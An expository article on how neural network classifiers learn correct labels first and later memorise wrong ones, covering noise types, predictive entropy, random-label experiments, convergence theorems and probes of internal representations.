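# How neural networks memorise wrong labels, and what this does to their uncertainty during training

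## Label noise, empirical risk minimisation and predictive entropy

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a classifier's training data. For example, a photograph of a wolf may be labelled "husky", or a melanoma "mole", and the training procedure treats these labels as correct. A large neural network trained on such data usually learns the correct labels first, and for a while it predicts the true class even for many mislabelled examples. With more training it can come to reproduce the wrong labels too, which researchers call memorisation. As its prediction for an example changes from the true class to the wrong label, its uncertainty can rise before it falls. If that rise were regular enough, it might reveal labelling errors in datasets too large to check by hand.

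### Training on the labels as given

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and outputs one probability for each class on a fixed list. A neural network first computes a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the score of class k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and fish become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, here dog.

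Training adjusts the network's parameters until these probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The fit is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, defines as the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the example's label. In the case above, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41, if the label is "dog", and 2.41 if the label is "fish". Each training step takes a small batch of examples and makes the small parameter change that would lower the batch's average loss fastest. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and experiments on label noise typically run for a hundred epochs or more.

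An example's given label is the one attached to it in the training set, and its true label is the class it belongs to. An example is mislabelled if these differ and clean if they agree. The noise rate is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. The loss uses only the given label. Each training step raises the score of that label by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives it, so an example strongly affects the parameters when its given label has a very low probability. Once the network has begun to recognise the classes, it gives very low probabilities to the given labels of many mislabelled examples.

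The principle behind the procedure is empirical risk minimisation: among the functions available, choose one with the lowest average loss on the training examples, with no allowance for errors in their labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls it the most important paradigm for learning, and explains why wrong labels need not defeat it. Suppose there are two classes, and each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the example. A classifier that errs on a fraction R of examples disagrees with a given label in two cases: when it errs and the label did not flip, and when it is right and the label did. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

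R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

With η = 0.2, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the given labels, and one with a true error of 30% disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, although both measured errors are higher than the true ones.

That argument concerns expected disagreement over examples in general. The result can differ on the training set if the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training label, including random ones. If 200 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, a classifier that always predicts the true class has a training error of 20%. A network that has also memorised the 200 wrong labels has a training error of zero, so it is the better solution under empirical risk minimisation.

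### Where wrong labels come from

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) lists the common shortcuts for labelling data: crowdsourcing, scraping examples from the web through search engines, and writing rules that assign labels automatically. One rule in their benchmark marks any film review that contains the word "pleasant" as positive. Together, the rules for that dataset get 26% of the labels wrong.

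Even carefully labelled datasets contain errors. Researchers still compare vision systems on the 2012 labels of ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set, which is used for testing. Seven trained annotators did the work with suggestions from several models, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Most people would miss others, such as a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", a near-identical species. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The 12% figure covers only the validation set, not the training images.

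The 12% consists of 4,150 images whose old label is wrong but which fit another of the 1,000 classes, and 1,886 that show no object from any of those classes. A third of all the images contain objects from more than one class. The true label, "the class to which the example belongs", is therefore an idealisation, reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for photographs of a cluttered desk.

Error rates are higher when a dataset relies on one annotator per image. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) reports that 17.23% of such labels are wrong for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 40.20% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real-world datasets. Experiments that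 train networks at 20% or 40% noise are therefore within the range that occurs in practice, though towards its upper end.

### Symmetric, pair-flip and instance-dependent noise

Experimenters need to know which labels are wrong to measure what a network does with them, so they usually take a dataset with trustworthy labels and deliberately corrupt some of them. The pattern of corruption matters as much as the amount.

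Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With noise rate τ and N classes, each wrong label appears on a fraction τ/(N − 1) of a class's examples. In a dataset of handwritten digits with 40% noise, 60% of the threes keep the label 3, and each of the other nine labels appears on about 4.4% of them. With these ten classes, the true label remains the most common one within its class until the noise rate reaches 90%.

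Under pair-flip noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, apply it to digits by adding one to the true label, so a mislabelled 3 always becomes a 4 and a mislabelled 9 becomes a 0. At 40% noise, 60% of the threes are labelled 3 and 40% are labelled 4. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, 60% would still be labelled 3, but each wrong label would appear on only about 4.4%. Above 50% pair-flip noise, the wrong label would be the majority and the training data would no longer favour the true one, which is why Baygorrea and Gomes stop at 40%.

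In both patterns, the probability of error doesn't depend on the individual example, so a neat three is as likely to be mislabelled as an illegible one. In instance-dependent noise, it depends on the input as well as on its class. For example, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that early melanomas may resemble benign moles, so they are more likely than advanced ones to be labelled "mole". Most real labelling errors, including the sidewinder, are probably of this kind. Song and colleagues found that most methods for training with noisy labels dealt only with instance-independent noise, because instance-dependent noise is hard to model.

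Noise rates from different experiments are not always comparable. Some experimenters select a share ρ of the examples and redraw their labels from all N classes, so some redrawn labels are correct by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes give the expected share of wrong labels as ρ(N − 1)/N. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels makes 36% of them wrong, and redrawing every label makes 90% wrong.

### Entropy, loss and prediction variance

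Predictive entropy measures how widely the network's output spreads over the classes for one example. It is the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. A class with probability zero contributes nothing. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N classes are equally likely. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* illustrates this with a die: a fair one has entropy ln 6, and loading it lowers the figure because some results become more predictable.

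With ten classes, the maximum predictive entropy is ln 10, about 2.30, which occurs when the output is uniform. An output split evenly between two classes has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. An output with 98% on one class and 2% spread evenly over the other nine has entropy 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 6.11, about 0.14. The loss also depends on which class is the given label.

| Output over ten classes | Entropy | Loss if the given label is a most probable class | Loss if it is any other class |
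|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on each class | 2.30 | 2.30 | (no other class) |
| 50% on each of two classes | 0.69 | 0.69 | unbounded |
| 98% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.14 | 0.02 | 6.11 |

The unbounded entry is the negative logarithm of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero from finite scores, so in practice this loss is very large but finite.

The last row is the one that matters for mislabelled examples. Suppose the network puts 98% on the true class of a mislabelled example early in training, and 98% on its wrong given label at the end. The loss falls from 6.11 to 0.02, but the entropy is 0.14 both times. In between, probability has to move from one class to the other, and if the two classes share it for a while, the entropy rises towards 0.69 and then falls again. The formula for entropy does not include the label, so Li and colleagues describe entropy as "blind to label correctness".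 A hard clean example, which has a correct label but is slow for the network to learn, may also have high entropy.

The term "predictive entropy" is used for two different quantities. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) it is the entropy of a single network's softmax output, as in the table. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) it is the entropy of the average output over many passes through a network, each with random changes inside the network. Similarly, when outputs are averaged over examples, the entropy of the mean output can be high even if every prediction is confident. For ten images, one from each class, each with 98% on its own class, the mean entropy is 0.14, but the mean output is uniform and has entropy 2.30. In the main experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, the entropy of the mean output stayed above 99% of its maximum throughout, regardless of how individual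 predictions changed, so a useful curve has to average the entropies.

Prediction variance measures how much a network's output changes across epochs. Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, compute it as the variance of the probability on the given label, over the last 15 epochs in most of their experiments. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the standard deviation of the same probability over all epochs. Entropy can be high when variance is low, and low when variance is high. An output that stays at 50% dog and 50% cat for fifteen epochs has an entropy of 0.69 and a variance of zero. An output that alternates each epoch between 98% dog, 2% cat and the reverse has an entropy of only 0.10 at every epoch, but its probability for "dog" has a standard deviation of about 0.48. Low variance does not mean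 that the label is right. When Shin and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the mislabelled examples had variances close to zero at epoch 50 because the probability on their wrong labels had stayed very small.

### Three questions about training with wrong labels

Baygorrea and Gomes track whether and when a network trained by empirical risk minimisation fits the wrong labels. They measure the memorised fraction, the share of mislabelled examples for which the network predicts the given label. This fraction is near zero if the network has learned the classes and none of the errors, and it reaches one when the network has fitted every error.

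The rise and fall of entropy in the dog-and-cat arithmetic depends on the network starting out confident in the true class and on probability passing directly from that class to another. A network that never became confident in the true class would start from a higher entropy and might show no rise.

To find the errors from such curves, someone who has only the given labels and the recorded outputs needs a score for each example, such as its loss or its average entropy. The usual measure of how well a score separates mislabelled examples from clean ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *LxCIM* (2025) gives its probabilistic interpretation, which for label errors is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. Suppose two mislabelled examples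 have losses of 6.1 and 0.9, and three clean ones have losses of 0.02, 0.7 and 2.3. The mislabelled example has the higher loss in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the remaining pair, the clean example with a loss of 2.3, which the network has been slow to learn, scores higher than the mislabelled example with a loss of 0.9.

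## Fitting random labels in a finite number of training steps

A network with enough parameters can in principle reproduce every wrong label in its training set, but that doesn't determine whether ordinary training will find such a solution, or in how many steps. The simplest test is to train on labels unrelated to the images, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this test on standard image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

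### The experiment of Zhang and colleagues

They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image), and two multilayer perceptrons, which feed all the pixels into layers of 512 units. These networks have 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image.

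In the main test, they replaced every label with a class drawn uniformly at random once, before training, so each image kept the same label in every epoch. This gave a noise rate of 90% on CIFAR-10. In a milder version, they redrew each label with probability p, which gave a noise rate of 0.9p. In other tests, they altered the images instead of the labels, either shuffling the pixels of each image differently or replacing them with Gaussian noise.

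Zhang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure) as for true labels. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, shrinking the step size by 5% per epoch, and in the main runs they switched off explicit regularisers, which are commonly used to limit overfitting.

| Network (CIFAR-10, no explicit regularisers) | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
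|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Even the worst result in the third column leaves only 330 of the 50,000 random labels unfitted. Test accuracy is at chance, as it must be with random labels. The networks also fitted the shuffled and Gaussian images. At every intermediate level of corruption they fitted the whole training set, and their test error climbed steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. So a network trained on partly wrong labels can learn something about the classes from the correct labels and still memorise the wrong ones.

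ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, is harder to fit. The full-size Inception V3 fitted 99.53% of the true labels but 95.20% of the random ones, which left about 61,000 randomly labelled images unfitted. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for random labels and thought that some tuning would probably close the gap.

Regularisers made less difference than one might expect. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the ImageNet figure to 87.81%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 91.18%. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the larger perceptron still reached 100% and the smaller perceptron 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted random labels on images that Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped (99.93%) or flipped and rotated (99.28%) afresh in each epoch. For those two runs they changed the settings,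 raising a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999 and training for longer. The weight-decay runs show that each model's default strength doesn't reliably prevent memorisation, though a stronger penalty might.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label test with a perceptron, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network for sequences). The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly.

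The experiment drew attention because it challenged the standard explanation of why classifiers work on new data. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, classical statistical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and true error by the capacity of the model class, roughly its ability to fit any possible labels. If a network can fit random labels, its capacity is too large for the bound to be informative. The experiment is more directly relevant to label noise, because it shows that the same Inception network, trained in the same way, can either classify 86% of test images correctly or memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, depending only on the labels it receives.

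### How long fitting takes

Zhang and colleagues report that random labels lengthened training only by "a small constant factor", and that the time to converge grew with the share of corrupted labels. With random labels, the loss hardly changed at first and then fell quickly. The network began to fit images made of random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. They suggest this is because two photographs of horses resemble each other more than two images of noise do, which makes it harder to give the horses different labels.

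The shrinking step size makes these timings harder to interpret. It falls by 5% per epoch, so after 50 epochs it is 8% of its original value, and a network that starts to fit late does so with small steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses a constant step size for this reason.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, provide cleaner numbers. They trained convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 100 epochs, and recorded the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. For their network of four times the base width, with batch size and step size held fixed, the results followed

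t₉₅(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. The constant b was nearly the same for true and random labels, between 72,000 and 78,000, while a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. On the full dataset this gives about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones. On 3,125 images it gives about 34 and 59.

The network needs fewer epochs to fit random labels when there are more of them. This is surprising because one random label carries no information about another, but an epoch on more images also contains more training steps. With 3,125 images, an epoch has about 29 steps, so 59 epochs take some 1,700 steps. With 50,000 images, an epoch has 463 steps, so 36 epochs take nearly 17,000. The network sees each image fewer times but takes about ten times as many steps. Attri and Guth ran each configuration once and offer the formula as a description of their data,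 not as a law.

The measured fitting time also depends on how accuracy is scored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how long small Transformers take to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. Scoring accuracy during each epoch, with dropout still active, gave fitting times two to fourteen times longer than scoring the network after the epoch. Of the 4,400 runs, 1,076 did not reach 99% within their training budget.

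### Why a small network has enough capacity

Zhang and colleagues also proved that for any n distinct points in d dimensions and any n numerical labels, there is a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights that outputs exactly those labels. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The construction first projects every point onto a direction a, which turns each point into a single number. Almost any direction gives n different numbers, ordered as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The network has n hidden units, where unit j outputs max(x − bⱼ, 0), and the thresholds are set so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates the first two, and so on. The output weights are chosen in the same order. Each weight sets the output for its own point without changing the outputs for earlier points, because its unit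 is off there. This takes d weights for the direction, n for the thresholds and n for the output.

Suppose three points land at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first point gives 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third gives 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. We could solve for the weights in the same way for any other three desired outputs.

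For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, d is 2,352 and the formula gives 102,352 weights. A classifier needs ten outputs, but they can all share the direction and the thresholds, so the total is about 552,000 weights. The smallest network in the table has more than twice that many.

The theorem requires the points to be distinct, because no network can fit two identical images with different labels. It also proves only that a network fitting the labels exists. The network it constructs projects the points onto an arbitrary line and acts as a lookup table along that line. Its weights become enormous when two projected points lie close together, as many of 50,000 would. Nobody expects gradient descent to find that solution.

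### Why gradient descent gets there

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent does find some solution, for a simple kind of network. It has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output. Training starts from random weights, adjusts only the hidden layer, and minimises the squared difference between outputs and labels. The inputs have length 1, and no two of them are parallel. Write y for the list of n labels, u(k) for the network's n outputs after k steps, and η for the step size. If the network is wide enough and η is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights,

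‖y − u(k)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖y − u(0)‖².

The total squared error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The labels can be anything bounded, including random ones.

λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix whose entry for inputs i and j is their dot product multiplied by the probability that a random unit is active for both. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The proof uses the fact that a small training step multiplies the vector of errors by roughly I − ηH, where H is the same matrix computed from the network's actual units. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, every pattern of errors shrinks. H changes only when units switch on or off for particular inputs, and in a very wide network each unit's weights move so little that few units switch.

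Training therefore fits every label in a finite number of steps. If the labels are +1 and −1, every output has the right sign once the total squared error is below 1, because each output is then less than 1 away from its label. By the formula, this takes at most (2/ηλ₀) ln ‖y − u(0)‖² steps.

These conditions are far from practice. The width must be of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where λ₀ can't exceed one half. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, whereas the perceptrons of Zhang and colleagues had 512 units per layer. The step size must be of order λ₀/n². With 1,000 examples, the guarantee requires more than 60 million steps if the unspecified constant is one. Du and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 points ran for 100 epochs.

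Attri and Guth's measurements suggest that the condition is very loose. The width their networks needed to fit random labels within 100 epochs grew roughly as n to the power 0.4. Fitting 16 times as many images therefore took about three times the width, whereas the theorem requires nearly 17 million times. Their networks were convolutional and used a different loss, so the comparison is rough, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

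Later theorems allow narrower networks. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky showed that a width growing as a power of log n is enough for the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) requires a width of order log n when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, which is more realistic for random high-dimensional points than for photographs.

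The same approach explains why random labels take longer to fit. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, for wide networks with small starting weights, the loss after k steps is approximately ½‖(I − ηH)ᵏy‖², with H now fixed at its wide-network value. The labels can be split into components along the eigenvectors of H, and the error in each component shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ. If ηλ is 0.5 for one component and 0.005 for another, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error in the first and 5% in the second. On two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and random labels did not. This difference may also help explain why networks usually fit correct labels first when a dataset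 contains both kinds.

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proved that, for clustered data, a network must move rather far from its starting point to fit wrong labels. This is compatible with each unit barely moving. In Du and colleagues' bound, the distance each unit travels falls as 1/√m, but there are m units, so the bound on the combined distance does not shrink with width.

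### Fitted labels and certain predictions

In all these experiments, a network counts as having fitted a label when that label is its top prediction, even if the label's probability is low. Suppose there are ten classes, and the wrong label it was given scores m higher than the other nine, which have equal scores. Softmax then gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ).

| Lead m of the given label | Its probability | Loss | Predictive entropy (nats) |
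|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.80 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 |

Training accuracy on this example is 100% in every row. In the first row, though, the entropy is almost the maximum of ln 10.

The predicted class flips to the given label as soon as that label's score takes the lead, which can happen after finitely many steps. The label's probability p equals 1 only if the lead is infinite, and finitely many steps of finite size can't produce that. The gradient on the label's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it also shrinks as p grows. Some entropy therefore remains after any finite number of steps. With the squared loss that Du and colleagues use, the target is a finite number that the output can reach.

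The remaining entropy may be negligible. At a lead of 20, the probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a hundred million, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The remaining entropy matters more in runs that end before interpolation or soon after it, when some wrong labels have only a small lead.

For this reason, Attri and Guth had to use two stopping rules. To find out whether a network could fit its labels, they stopped at 100% training accuracy. To follow uncertainty, they trained 20 networks on the same random labels for up to 100 epochs, stopping earlier if the mean entropy was below 0.1% of its maximum (about 0.002 nats) and other conditions were met. Entropy on the training images fell towards zero. On test images the networks also became more confident, but they increasingly disagreed with one another and their accuracy stayed near chance, so low entropy does not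 show that a network has learned anything about an image.

### What survives inside the network

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks that have memorised wrong labels do badly on test images but still retain much of their information about the classes. They redrew some of the training labels and trained networks until training accuracy reached 99–100%, or for 500 epochs. Then, without changing the network, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes the outputs of one inner layer as its input.

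For each class, their probe takes the layer's outputs for all training images with that label and finds the directions in which these outputs vary most. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's output. The probe uses the same corrupted labels that the network was trained on. When they redrew 80% of the labels at random, which made 72% wrong, a perceptron trained on MNIST classified 34% of test images correctly, while the probe on its later layers classified over 80% correctly. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the network got 25% right and the probe about 75%. The probe was more accurate than the network on at least one layer in every combination of network, dataset and partial corruption except ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels redrawn.

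The probe can also recover the true classes of mislabelled training images. With 40% of MNIST labels redrawn, 36% were wrong. The probe on a middle layer still gave over 90% of the training images their true label. Even if it classified every clean image correctly, it must have done the same for at least 72% of the mislabelled ones, even though the network had learned to reproduce their wrong labels.

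When 80% of the labels are redrawn at random, 28% of the images labelled "3" are still threes, and each other digit makes up only 8%. A summary of all the images labelled "3" therefore leans towards the true class, although a network can fit each image separately. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) compared such summaries with logistic regression, a probe trained to minimise the loss on the corrupted labels. In most cases the probe's accuracy on at least one or two layers rose and fell with the network's own, and it was often less accurate than the summaries. They also replaced the output weights with the main direction for each class in the last hidden layer. In many cases this improved test accuracy without further training.

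It is less clear how much of this the networks learned. The same paper includes probes of untrained networks, which already scored well above chance because a wide random layer preserves much of the information in the image. During training, probe accuracy rose together with the network's test accuracy, then fell less than test accuracy once memorisation set in. In ResNet-18's earliest layer, probe accuracy was roughly flat throughout, so "retained" there means little more than that training did not destroy the information in the input.

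In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) used a different method to find where label noise causes a loss of information. They checked whether each image's nearest neighbour in one layer was still a near neighbour in another layer or another network. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer was almost equivalent whether the training labels were clean or moderately noisy. Information was lost between that layer and the class scores, and the loss grew with the noise.

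Completely random labels did more harm. Umar and colleagues had a network memorise random labels on MNIST, then trained a classifier on its hidden layer with the true labels. This classifier did worse than the same classifier trained on a layer of untrained random weights. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's 2025 experiments, a probe built with the true labels reached 95% test accuracy on a perceptron trained on fully random MNIST labels. The two results are compatible, because a probe can do very well on MNIST and still do worse than it would have on the untrained network.

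A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images, though not about their classes. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved, for images modelled as Gaussian data, that the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions as the data. They observed the same alignment on real images. They then trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and it went on to learn 25,000 new images faster than a newly initialised network, whether the new labels were real or random. When they changed the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes, the earlier training slowed learning instead, which they traced to later layers that had specialised in the random labels.

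## Why correct labels are usually learned before wrong ones

Networks trained on photographs or handwritten digits usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, mainly because the correct labels are consistent with one another. Most pictures labelled "dog" show dogs, and training on any of these makes the network more likely to answer "dog" for other pictures of dogs, including those labelled "cat". The network's capacity does not determine this order, because a network that can fit 50,000 random labels can also fit any mixture of right and wrong ones.

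### The order of learning on digits and photographs

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained two-layer perceptrons with 4,096 units per layer on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random classes, which made about 18% to 72% of all training labels wrong. Accuracy on held-out validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

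The researchers also measured how complicated the learned function was. They called an image critical if changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change the predicted class. The share of critical validation images rose sharply when the networks moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones. So the networks first learned a simple function that fit most of the data, then made it more complicated to fit the exceptions.

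However, networks do not learn all correct labels at the same time. In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. With random labels, the examples differed much less in how often they were misclassified. So some correctly labelled examples are hard to learn from nearly any starting point, and a network may still be learning them when it begins to memorise wrong labels.

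Falling validation accuracy is indirect evidence, because it does not show what the network predicts for the mislabelled training images. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, counted those predictions. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 40% of the labels at random, which makes about 36% of them wrong. At each epoch they sorted the mislabelled images by whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong given label, or neither. Early in training, the network came to predict the true class for many of these images. That number later fell, and by the end the network had memorised the wrong labels.

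Other experiments show the same pattern. At epoch 5, the perceptrons trained by Baygorrea and Gomes predicted the true class for 96.3% of mislabelled examples at the lowest noise level and 82.8% at the highest. In *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels*, Lu and He (2024) found that early in training on CIFAR-10, the layer before the output still placed most mislabelled images among images of their true class: 88.96% at 40% noise and 82.8% at 60% noise.

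### A theorem for a linear classifier

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that early learning also occurs in a linear classifier trained on two clouds of points, so it does not require a deep network. One class is centred on a vector v of length 1 and the other on −v. Each example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The best classifier uses the sign of a point's component along v to predict its class.

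A share Δ of the labels is redrawn at random from the two classes, so the noise rate τ is Δ/2. The theorem assumes that σ is a small constant, and that the number of examples n and the dimension d both grow while d/n stays between 1 − τ and 1. With 20% noise and 12,000 examples, d would have to be between 9,600 and 12,000.

The classifier has one weight vector θ. Let y be 1 if an example's given label is the first class and 0 if it is the second, and let q be the probability the classifier gives to the first class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

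∇L = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

a sum of inputs, each weighted by prediction minus label. Gradient descent moves θ in the opposite direction.

At the start, θ is random and every q is close to one half, so every example has nearly the same weight. A clean example from either class moves θ by ½v plus noise, and a mislabelled one moves it by −½v plus noise. With 20% of the labels wrong, the average step along v is ½(0.8 − 0.2)v = 0.3v. If d is 10,000 and σ is 0.1, the noise in a single example has length 10, ten times that of v, but averaging over 12,000 examples reduces its contribution to about 0.05. The first steps therefore move θ mainly along v.

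A mislabelled example pulls its own score towards its wrong label by an amount equal to its weight (½) times its squared length (101), divided by n (12,000), or about 0.004. All the examples together move the same score by about 0.3 towards the true class, about 70 times as much, so the classifier starts to predict the true class for the mislabelled example.

The average push along v shrinks as the classifier improves. Suppose the classifier gives every example a probability s of belonging to its true class. Clean examples then have weight 1 − s and mislabelled ones have weight s, so the average push is 0.8(1 − s) − 0.2s = 0.8 − s. It reaches zero when s is 0.8, the share of correct labels. Each example's push along its own noise remains, and at that point it is four times as strong for mislabelled examples as for clean ones.

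The theorem makes this precise in three claims, which hold with probability approaching 1 as n and d grow:

- **Early learning.** Let T be the first step at which θ·v reaches 0.1. Until then, the cosine of the angle between the direction of descent and v is at least 1/6, whereas a random direction would be almost perpendicular to v. The share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from at most 50.01% at the start to more than 99.99% at T.
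- **Shifting gradients.** Between the start and T, the weights of clean examples shrink and those of mislabelled examples grow. On a scale where the weights start near 1 in size and can reach 2, the mean square falls by more than 0.05 for clean examples and rises by more than 0.05 for mislabelled ones.
- **Memorisation.** As the number of steps goes to infinity, the classifier fits every given label.

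High dimension makes a random θ nearly perpendicular to v, so the classifier begins at chance. It also makes memorisation possible at the end of training. A linear classifier can fit all the labels only if a flat boundary separates the examples by given label. In two dimensions, no line could do this for thousands of points with a fifth of the labels wrong. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise makes the points' directions different enough for such a boundary to exist. The proof works by counting the ways a flat boundary can split n points, and shows that if d/n exceeds 1 − τ, the given labels almost certainly match one of them. Gradient descent on the logistic loss is known to find such a boundary when one exists.

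The bound on d/n is probably far from tight. It requires 0.95n dimensions at 5% noise but only 0.5n when the labels are completely random, although labels that mostly follow one direction should not be harder to separate than random ones. It requires more dimensions when fewer labels are wrong because the proof allows for the worst possible arrangement of the splits it cannot rule out.

The proof also requires a small σ, because its last step for the 99.99% figure works only if σ is below about 0.005. But in a numerical example with σ = 0.1 and 50 points in 100 dimensions, Liu, Razavian and colleagues still saw the classifier predict the true labels first and memorise the wrong ones later.

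The theorem does not establish when memorisation happens. T is at least of the order of one over the step size, which is a lower limit on how long early learning lasts, and the third claim concerns only the limit of infinite training. The theorem also does not cover networks whose internal features change during training.

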